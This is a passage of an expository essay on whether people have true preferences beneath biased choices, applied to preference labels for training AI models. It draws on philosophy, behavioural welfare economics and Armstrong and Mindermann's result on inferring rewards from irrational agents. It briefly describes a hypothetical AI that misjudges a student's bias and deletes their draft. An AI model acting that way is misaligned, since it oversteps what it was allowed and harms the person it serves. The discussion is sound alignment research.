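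Sobel replies that idealising makes people more accurate about what their options are like, not about an independent truth about value. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleans their palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each one and tries them in different orders. The people running the test don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. The correct favourite is simply the one the taster likes best, but some ways of finding it out are better than others. A developer who swaps the order of two answers, or gives annotators a rest, can justify doing so in the same way. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the imagined thing and not for the real one.

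This is a good answer where people can agree on what the options are like. It explains why the late-shift annotator should learn the treaty's date before rating an answer about it. It is less helpful with communion, because Catholics and atheists disagree about what happens when an unbeliever receives the bread. Philosophers haven't settled the general question either. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* rejects Sobel's defence, though Enoch concedes that subjectivists are better placed if they openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

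### The authority of the informed self

One of the arguments in Connie Rosati's 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* is against Premise 6. Norlin's (1995) review of the article illustrates the argument with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy that she lacks to understand how this feels to them. That self might want her to stop, but she may not care what it wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it for an imaginary self who loves it.

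The annotator could object even more strongly, since the atheist she would become may be exactly the person she prays not to become. But she can't dismiss that self entirely. If she believes because she thinks the evidence supports her faith, she should be troubled to learn that more evidence would end it. Rosati doesn't insist that the two selves be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, Rosati allows that the informed self could have authority if it answers the concerns that made us seek a better viewpoint.

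Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the person knows everything about their options. They might not apply to a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Correcting many annotation errors takes even less knowledge, such as the date of a treaty, which an annotator can learn without any change of character.

Railton's advice version is another reply, because the informed self no longer has to share the actual person's desires. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. We can learn little about what is good for the labourer from the informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem, but the informed self could still give him sensible advice.

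Shemmer worries that nothing in the theory guarantees sensible advice. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and toil for the labourer would meet the conditions on knowledge and reasoning. We can't require him to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Shemmer therefore tries a weaker requirement, that the informed self could in principle justify the advice to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust.

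This greatly limits the advice that the informed self can justify. It can justify a warning that the glass contains petrol, since the actual person already wants to live. But if someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, Shemmer argues, the informed self can't justify telling them to want vanilla merely because the informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer considers this a defect, since we ordinarily think vanilla could be good for someone who has never tasted it.

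The caution is useful for correcting labels, though. Shemmer imagines that a person's informed self has converted to a religion when the facts permitted this but did not require it, and argues that it would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert merely because the informed self wants it. The same should hold if the informed self has lost their faith. If the facts leave room for both belief and unbelief, the annotator's rating of 2 stands. If she had marked an answer down for misquoting the Gospel when the quotation was accurate, her rating would rest on a factual error, which anyone could demonstrate by showing her the passage.

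### Holding many lives in one mind

Premise 7 requires the ideal judge to be a possible person. Sobel had doubted that such a person is possible in a 1994 article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and in the later paper he recalls one of his examples, in which someone has to learn what each of their possible first kisses would be like. After a few, they can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody. More generally, experiencing one life can remove the innocence or ignorance that another life depends on.

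Rosati argues along the same lines. In Norlin's summary, living a life of sympathy or a life of obtuseness changes a person's tastes, whereas eating one flavour of ice cream doesn't. To appreciate both lives fully, the ideal judge would have to adapt so completely to each that no settled personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin replies that this shows such a judge is hard to imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible.

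A fully informed annotator would need to know what it is like to take communion while certain that Christ is present, and also while certain that he isn't. She can't be certain of both at once, and remembering a belief is different from holding it. Real people who have held both beliefs in turn still disagree, because some left the church and others joined it, and both groups often say that they now see clearly.

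One response is to adopt a standard that is easier to meet than experience of every possible life. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and that the philosopher David Lewis required an accurate imagination instead of every fact. But people with no false beliefs can still disagree about what matters, so these weaker standards would also remove fewer deviations.

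### When ideal selves disagree

Even if ideal judges are possible, they may disagree. Suppose the annotator reads widely in biblical criticism and then spends a year in a convent, or does the two in the opposite order. Both versions of her have read the same books and lived in the same place, but one might end up an atheist and the other a nun. We can't say which of them judged correctly, because informed judgement was supposed to define what is correct.

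The choice of conditions raises the same difficulty. Brandt's procedure and Harsanyi's can give opposite verdicts on the two. Sobel quotes the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who argues that "there is no way to choose between them" without looking at the results. Sobel thinks there is, because some procedures give people a more accurate picture of their options than others. Requiring accuracy rules out brainwashing, but it doesn't determine whether the convent should come before or after the books.

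If the annotator chooses the procedure herself, her choice could be a mistake. She might, for example, choose to study only with her priest. Asking which procedure she would choose if she were ideally informed is circular, since someone must first decide what counts as ideally informed.

A more promising reply combines the two. Idealisation first rules out every version of her that relies on false beliefs or bad reasoning. From her present standpoint, she then decides which of the remaining versions to trust. If some fully informed versions keep their faith, she may choose one of those, and the rating stands. If they all lose it, she has no such option. This leaves the final choice to her but doesn't let her decide what the facts are. The drawback is that she chooses with all her present limitations, including whatever made idealising seem necessary.

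Yudkowsky measures the disagreement instead of resolving it. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. As these grow, the AI should act less on the extrapolation, and if the result is too chaotic it should stop and not guess. Ideal selves who disagree about communion may still agree about much else. For example, hardly any version of the late-shift annotator would want an assistant to give the wrong date for a treaty.

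Yudkowsky also thinks an uncertain extrapolation can justify preventing something more easily than bringing something about. Applied to annotation, this would make it easier to justify ignoring a label than reversing it. A developer who doubts the 2 might give it less weight, but replacing it with an 8 would mean claiming to know what the annotator would think after years of study.

Yudkowsky recommends that people helping one another stop where the other person would readily agree. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with other people for their own good. He allows an AI to go further, but developers are in the same position as a person helping a friend. They can show the late-shift annotator the date of the treaty and ask for a new rating. The Catholic annotator has probably already heard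 most of the arguments against God and still gives the answer a 2, so by this rule her rating would stand.

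## Whether a true preference lies beneath the mistakes

Telling the late-shift annotator the treaty's date may recover a preference for an accurate answer that ignorance had hidden. But a person may have no settled preference between two answers and pick one only because of how the developer words the question, in which case there is no preference for a correction to recover.

Economists have met the same difficulty in welfare economics, the study of how policies make people better or worse off. Their standard approach is to infer what is good for people from what they choose. This works only if people's preferences are complete (of any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent), transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C) and independent of the context in which they choose. Experiments have shown that people's preferences often do depend on context.

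### The same options, different choices

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students said, for each of a range of sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

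A better-known case involves a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) reports that 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose the certain option.

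Some inconsistencies are easy to resolve. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, because we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, but there is no similar way to rank a mug against three dollars.

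### Purifying preferences

Many behavioural economists respond to such findings with preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, for example, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to steer people towards those choices, and say that this makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

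In a more technical version, the economist Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues estimate the distortion and subtract it. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives too much weight to some probabilities and more weight to losses than to equal gains. The doctor resets both weightings to neutral values, keeps the rest of the model, and uses it to choose. A developer who estimated an annotator's biases and subtracted them from the labels would be doing much the same.

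The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They record each choice together with its "ancillary conditions", features of the situation, such as the layout of a counter, that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to the planner. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The planner may first discard choices made in conditions that impair a person's ability to attend to information, process it or act on it.

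Suppose the late-shift annotator compares the long and short answers about the armistice on four occasions:

| | Long answer first | Short answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning** | Chooses long | Chooses short |
| **Last hour of the shift** | Chooses long | Chooses long |

The annotator has chosen each answer at least once, so neither is better by this rule. Discarding the evening labels because tiredness impairs attention would still leave no ranking, since in the morning the annotator picks whichever answer comes first. To get a ranking, the developer would also have to discard the labels from one of the two orders, but neither order impairs attention more than the other. Bernheim and Rangel would then tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

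It is often unclear which conditions are suspect. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. An economist could discard the late-afternoon choices because hunger distorts attention, or the earlier ones because people who have just had lunch forget what hunger is like.

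Bernheim later offered a stricter test, which Thoma (2020) sets out in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. A choice is a mistake if the person has misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Under this test, an annotator's choice can be a mistake if they misread a sentence on the screen. The hungry worker's choice is not a mistake, because they know what a Mars bar is.

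### The agent in the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on an implausible picture of human beings. In this picture, each of us has an inner agent who is perfectly rational and has consistent preferences, but who is trapped in a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information, miscalculates and fails to carry out the agent's decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means looking through the shell to find out what the agent wants.

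No behavioural economist claims that people are literally built this way, but critics object that the method only makes sense if they are, and that psychology provides no evidence for it. If people take cake because a prominent display draws their attention to it, they take fruit for the same reason when the fruit is prominent. Calling one of these choices correct adds nothing to the explanation.

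Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic thinking they call System 1. They say that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking, and that it may help with hard problems without being able to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

In their main example, a man called Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. Suppose he makes no false inference from the display, such as that the dish at the front is fresher. Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice will reveal what Joe really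 prefers.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and there is no known rule of reasoning for doing that. Suppose his reasoning leaves the choice open, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards the dish at the front. He breaks no rule by giving in to it. His choices then depend on the display, as Joe's do, and improving the reasoning has not revealed an underlying preference.

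A defender of purification could insist that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by making up a ranking, perhaps by deciding once and for all to put fruit first. He would then be consistent, but we would learn nothing about Joe, because Joe has made no such decision.

The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected his own preferences in a way that illustrates the problem. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices:

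- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage took the certain sum in the first choice and the option with the larger prize in the second, which broke the rules of his own theory of rational choice. If 100 lottery tickets decide the outcome, the options in each pair differ only on the same 11 tickets, and in the same way. Savage thought about those 11 tickets, found that he preferred the safer option, and changed his second answer. He felt that he had "corrected an error". But he could equally have become consistent by changing his first answer, because his theory required only that the two answers be consistent.

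The example also casts doubt on the doctor's method. In Bleichrodt's model, people who give Savage's first answer apply distorted weights to the probabilities. But they have just read the probabilities in the question and presumably believe them, so they choose as if they had false beliefs without having them.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person really prefers without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we have good evidence that health matters more to him than sweets, and that he would choose fruit if he made no mistake. This evidence is about the actual Joe, who can confirm or deny it.

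The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds detail to Joe's story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that life should have some room for spontaneity. When he isn't hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which of these situations brings out his true self, but his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or at the counter when we ask.

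This rejoinder is convincing for the Joe it describes, but some people are more like Hausman's Joe. If Joe regretted the cake wherever we asked him, including at the counter with the cake in his hand, we would have good reason to call his choice a mistake. Neither side's example shows how often people's regrets are this consistent, which is an empirical question.

Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. But two equally neutral questions can produce opposite answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a famous example with pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the second. These preference reversals seem to happen because choosing and pricing involve different mental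 operations. Infante and colleagues point out that neither method is obviously the biased one.

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of recalling preferences they already have. If the same is true of annotators, asking which of two answers is better could produce a different ranking from asking for a score out of ten for each. The developer couldn't choose between the rankings by finding out which one the annotators already held, because they might have held neither before they were asked.

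### Consistency without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck has tried to defend purification by redefining rationality. On Beck's account, a person is rational if their attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. Someone who intends to stay healthy and believes this requires eating fruit, but intends to eat cake instead, has attitudes that don't fit together. Their purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were made consistent with as little change as possible. This method compares sets of attitudes, so it requires no hidden agent.

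It answers the objection about psychology, but several consistent versions may be equally close. The person could switch to fruit, or keep the cake and give up the intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests breaking such ties with widely shared beliefs about welfare, for example that health is usually good for people. That may be sensible, but the tie-breaker comes from other people's views about what is good, not from the person's own preferences.

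Thoma identifies a dilemma for purifying preferences without imposing values on people. If the purified preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, as if from weakness of will. That seems false of most people who give Allais's answers. If the purified preferences are only what a person would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. A similar worry applies to Harsanyi's and Railton's idealised selves, although Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends such theories against the objection from inner rational agents.

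Thoma's solution is to start from people's underlying desires, such as the desire for health or pleasure. People construct preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and they can make mistakes, so a constructed preference can be wrong by the person's own standards. This also gives Bernheim and Rangel's method a better justification. If someone chooses the same option in every context, their desires probably favour it. If their choices vary and they have made no identifiable mistake, their desires probably don't settle which option is better.

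Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, extends the argument with the example of renting a flat. One flat is small and tasteful, with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. Someone might prefer the first after an annoying journey, and the second after seeing pictures of forests in the estate agent's office. Thoma grants that a rational person ought to settle on one, since otherwise an agent who charged for each change of mind could keep taking their money indefinitely. But that doesn't mean there is already an answer for an economist to discover. Economists who assume there is one tend to base it on their own values, for instance by presuming that shoppers really want the healthier snack.

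I find no reply in this exchange that restores a unique hidden preference in Joe's case.

### Four axioms that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) set the problem out formally. They define a context as a set of features that influence a choice without being relevant to which option is better for the person. The economist decides what is relevant, and the person might disagree. Four axioms then link choices to welfare:

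| Axiom | What it requires | What it implies for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option is better for a person only if they would choose it in at least one context, and it is better if they would choose it in all of them | Nothing, since he chooses each dish in some context |
| Choice context-independence | People choose the same way in every context | False of Joe |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for a person is the same in every context | One dish is better for him wherever it stands |
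| Consumer sovereignty | In every context, what a person chooses is what is better for them | Cake is better when it is at the front, and fruit when fruit is |

The first two axioms together imply the other two. If Joe's choices never varied, he would always choose the same dish, so by normative individualism that dish would be better for him in every context. But if his choices vary with the display, the last two axioms contradict each other, because consumer sovereignty makes the better dish depend on the display, which normative context-independence rules out.

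An earlier version, *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2022), is subtitled "an impossibility result". In it, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that when behaviour depends on context, it is hard to justify giving up consumer sovereignty and keeping normative context-independence, as purification does. Despite the subtitle, they conclude only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible". The two axioms clash logically, but this doesn't prove that Joe has no true preference. Ranking cake first everywhere or fruit first everywhere would satisfy both normative individualism and normative context-independence, so the economist needs some further reason to pick one.

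In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, the latest version of their paper, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025) no longer call this an impossibility result. They treat the principles as values that economists should openly choose between, and consider normative individualism the most important to keep. They also propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, under which we can't simply defer to a choice if the person is unaware of the irrelevant features that influenced it. Awareness isn't always enough, since people with an addiction may know what is influencing them and wish it weren't.

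### Choosing a context for the annotator

A reward model gives each answer a score, so it always represents a complete and transitive ranking, whether or not the annotators have one. Infante and colleagues call this kind of simplification regularisation. For example, an economist whose model of unemployment gives every worker one home must assign a single address to people who have two homes or none. This is harmless as long as nobody treats the assigned address as a finding about where those people live. Likewise, a developer can score two answers without claiming that the annotators had an underlying ranking of them.

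The order of the answers is the easiest context to deal with. If an annotator always picks the first answer and the developer randomises the order, each answer wins about half the time and the two scores are equal. But equal scores represent indifference, which is different from having no ranking. If Joe were indifferent between cake and fruit, he would choose the fruit if it were slightly better, whereas if he has no ranking, he might still take whatever is at the front.

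Other contexts have no neutral setting. Suppose the annotators' instructions open with examples either of cold replies to upset people or of confident factual errors. After reading the cold replies, 80% of annotators prefer the warm, slightly wrong answer about the armistice, but only 20% do after reading the factual errors. Assume that they have all noticed the error, and that their values don't determine how much warmth would make up for a wrong date. If three quarters of the labels come from annotators who read the cold replies, the warm answer wins 65% of comparisons and scores about 0.62 higher at β = 1. If three quarters come from those who read the factual errors, it scores 0.62 lower. An equal mixture gives a gap of zero, but it is also a choice of context, as are instructions with no examples, and neither is a better measure of what the annotators really think.

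The developer therefore has to choose a context and give reasons for it. The developer could ask annotators to imagine being the student on the night before the exam, because students in that position will read the answer. That is a good reason based on what the assistant is for, but it doesn't show that annotators reveal their true preferences when they imagine being students. To respect consumer autonomy, the developer could also tell annotators how the examples affect people's answers and let them revise their own. Some will change their labels, but others, like a Joe who is happy to let the display decide, may see no reason to.

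Thoma would instead leave the matter undetermined where people's desires don't settle it. An economist can publish an incomplete ranking, but an assistant still has to give the student one answer or the other. If the reward model scores both equally, training doesn't change their relative frequency, so the starting model's tendencies determine the choice that the annotators left open.

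## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from value

Joe's choices couldn't reveal a preference because they changed with the display. Suppose another customer, Mia, always picks cake over fruit, wherever the dishes stand. Under normative individualism, an economist would conclude that cake is better for her, assuming that people tend to choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some assumption of this kind, Mia's behaviour fits any preferences, however much of it we observe.

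### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1 and represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which takes any reward function and returns behaviour, meaning a choice of action for each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is the person's behaviour, then

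p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data can't help. But finding p and R from π is like finding two numbers from their sum. Their proof uses three pairs that always fit. For Mia, the pairs are:

| What Mia wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cake scores 1, fruit 0 | She takes whatever scores highest | Cake |
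| Cake scores −1, fruit 0 | She takes whatever scores lowest | Cake |
| Everything scores 0 | She takes cake whatever the scores are | Cake |

A woman who chooses cake could be a rational cake-lover, a perfectly anti-rational cake-hater, or someone who wants nothing and just acts this way. Her choices also fit a more believable account, in which she enjoys cake but cares more about her health and is too short-sighted to act on that priority.

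More generally, the theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as whether ten points are added to every score. But an assistant that orders Mia's lunch needs to know whether she loves or hates cake, because it should bring cake if she loves it and never if she hates it. Suppose that one dish is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always brings cake, its regret (the shortfall from the best result) could be 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in either case, and no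 other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalizes this result. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum for some reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule, Occam's razor, would pick out the true planner and reward. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument runs as follows:

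1. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour also generates it, since applying the planner to the reward gives π. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build each of the three odd pairs.
3. So the odd pairs are among the simplest that fit.
4. A believable pair has to contain more than the behaviour, because it also says which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.
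5. So the believable pair is probably more complex, and the razor favours the odd ones.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express simple operations briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture that the paper supports with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A believable pair must specify how much of each price is due to this bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgments also vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people assess even their own values differently when the order of survey questions changes. An account of someone's biases therefore also contains information about the person who wrote it.

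One objection to step 4 is that the believable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people's wants and biases really do cause it. A NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) called a formal version of this step a strong assumption that the draft had not justified, but found the reply convincing. The same reviewer thought the theorem about regret added little to Everitt's and that the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

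Another part of that result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and reward fit someone's behaviour, so do their opposites, which take only a couple of extra minus signs to write. In the usual form of Occam's razor, each additional binary digit halves a theory's initial probability. If the inverted pair needed three more digits, it would start out an eighth as probable as the original, and no observation of behaviour could lower that ratio.

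Scientists can invent equally strange rivals to any theory in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, describes invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. We don't need evidence against the angels, because both theories make the same predictions and we can use either. Mia's assistant needs more than predictions, because it has to act on what she wants, and the cake-lover and the cake-hater want opposite things.

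Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the odd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does, but it should still allow mixtures, such as one in which Mia loves cake at weekends but wants nothing on weekdays and takes cake anyway.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses the razor to argue against reward functions altogether. It argues that people act out what they have learned from their society, and that preferences result from this process rather than cause it. On this view, Mia is more like the customer who wants nothing and simply takes cake, and a developer would have no underlying reward to recover.

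### Normative assumptions

We constantly judge what other people want and when they are making a mistake, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not good. Other assumptions say how to resolve conflicts, for instance that moral values matter more than tastes, or how to idealise a person, for instance by removing their unconscious prejudices. Harsanyi's and Railton's conditions for an informed self are also normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong note that programmers may introduce such assumptions without noticing when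 they correct "obvious errors" in data.

The standard choice model, with a positive β, assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, which rules out the cake-hater. But the model also treats every consistent tendency as something the person wants.

People can reasonably disagree about what to assume. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, gives an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which you have promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going could reflect a bias, or it could show that you value living for the moment. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes another case. An AI might infer that a coffee drinker would prefer to drink less and that the habit is a mistake. By the same method, it might infer that people want heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake, since anyone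 who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it. Both inferences can fit the behaviour, and we reject the one about heroin because of what we already believe about addiction.

Evidence other than choices can help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that his cards are better. If we could see how her brain made the decision, we could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

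### Length and order

The same problem arises in preference data. Suppose that annotators choose between answers A and B according to

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Δr + γ × Δlength),

where Δr is r(A) − r(B), Δlength is how much longer A is, in hundreds of words, and γ is the strength of the pull towards longer answers. A developer might take r to be what the annotators value, and γ to be a bias. But now define another reward:

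r* = r + γ × length.

Then Δr* = Δr + γ × Δlength, so logistic(Δr*) equals logistic(Δr + γ × Δlength) for every possible comparison. If r* is the true reward, the annotators value length and have no bias.

Suppose that the long answer about the armistice has 200 more words than the short one, that r puts it 0.5 points lower because of the wrong date, and that γ is 0.6 per 100 words. The extra length then adds 1.2 points, which puts the long answer 0.7 points ahead, so annotators pick it 67% of the time. The reward r* puts the long answer 0.7 points higher, which also predicts 67%. More labels would only make the 67% estimate more precise. But an assistant that followed r would give the student the short answer, while one that followed r* would give the long one. The developer could also count half of γ as taste and half as bias, which would put the long answer 0.1 points ahead.

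An experiment can isolate the effect of length on choices. The developer could write two versions of an answer that contain the same information, one with 100 words of padding. By the formula above, annotators would pick the padded version 65% of the time, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the extra words make the answer better.

The order of presentation is different. Let δ be the advantage of coming first, and let Δr now be the whole gap between the two answers, including any effect of length. Then

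P(A chosen when A is first) = logistic(Δr + δ),

P(A chosen when A is second) = logistic(Δr − δ).

Suppose annotators choose the long answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The values inside the brackets must then be 1.39 and 0.20. Half their sum gives Δr = 0.79, and half their difference gives δ = 0.59. Without the order effect, annotators would choose the long answer 69% of the time.

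No change of reward can absorb δ the way r* absorbed γ, because the answer is the same in both positions and so must have the same score. This relies on the normative assumption that the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also allows a reward for picking whatever comes first, and Joe might say he has one if he likes to let the display decide. But the assumption is easy to defend here because the student receives a single answer, whose length can matter to them but whose position on an annotator's screen can't.

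Developers can measure the effect of fatigue in a similar way, by giving annotators similar comparisons at randomly chosen points in a shift. Randomising matters because ordinary data can mislead. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a user's expertise may influence both which answers they get to compare and which they prefer. Even a perfect experiment couldn't settle which label to keep, because that depends on which properties of an answer ought to count. It might show that grief changed the bereaved annotator's choice between condolence notes, but not that the earlier choice was better.

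*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a broader version of the result about length. It models the number inside the logistic function as

attention × reward gap + default,

where the default is a pull towards one answer that doesn't depend on the reward. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data exactly. The 67% above could come from an annotator with an attention level of 1, a reward gap of −0.5 and a default of 1.2. It could also come from an attention level of zero and a default of 0.7, which makes the annotator another version of the customer who wants nothing. A larger model, more labels of the same kind or a prior over rewards can't resolve this without further restrictions. If the developer rules out defaults, the choices do reveal which answer has the higher reward, but not by how much, because attention may differ from one comparison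 to the next.

Practical methods avoid the problem by deciding in advance what counts as bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates a separate bias for each annotator, but on an attribute that the method's user declares, such as length. That declaration is the normative assumption, and getting it wrong causes errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two length corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

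### Learning the biases

Paul Christiano had raised the underlying problem in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, where he asked how to separate the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part. One natural idea is to let machine learning find the biases and the reward together. Rohin Shah responds to this idea with "Not without more assumptions" in his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the theorem.

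In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how few assumptions are needed to learn human biases. They describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. If an AI wrongly attributed this to a weakness for short-term pleasures, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

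Their method trains a neural network to imitate a person's planner. It assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that they are close to rational or that the researchers know what they want in some of the tasks. Shah and colleagues tested it on twelve kinds of simulated people who moved around a grid with rewards on some squares. They then measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it acted on the inferred wants:

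| What the method assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks | about 90% |
| The person is close to rational | about 85% |
| The person plans consistently, and nothing else | between −4% and 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from the theorem, since without a further assumption the method can't tell a reward from its opposite. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For perfectly rational people, an exact planner reached 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, although the exact planner averaged only 72% across all twelve kinds of people.

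Economists use similar restrictions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine both preferences and beliefs, but that beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious, as when a player is trying to win a game. A developer could likewise measure how much padding sways annotators in comparisons that have a checkable answer, then subtract that effect elsewhere. But this assumes that length has the same effect everywhere, and extra words that only distract when someone asks for a date may comfort someone who is frightened.

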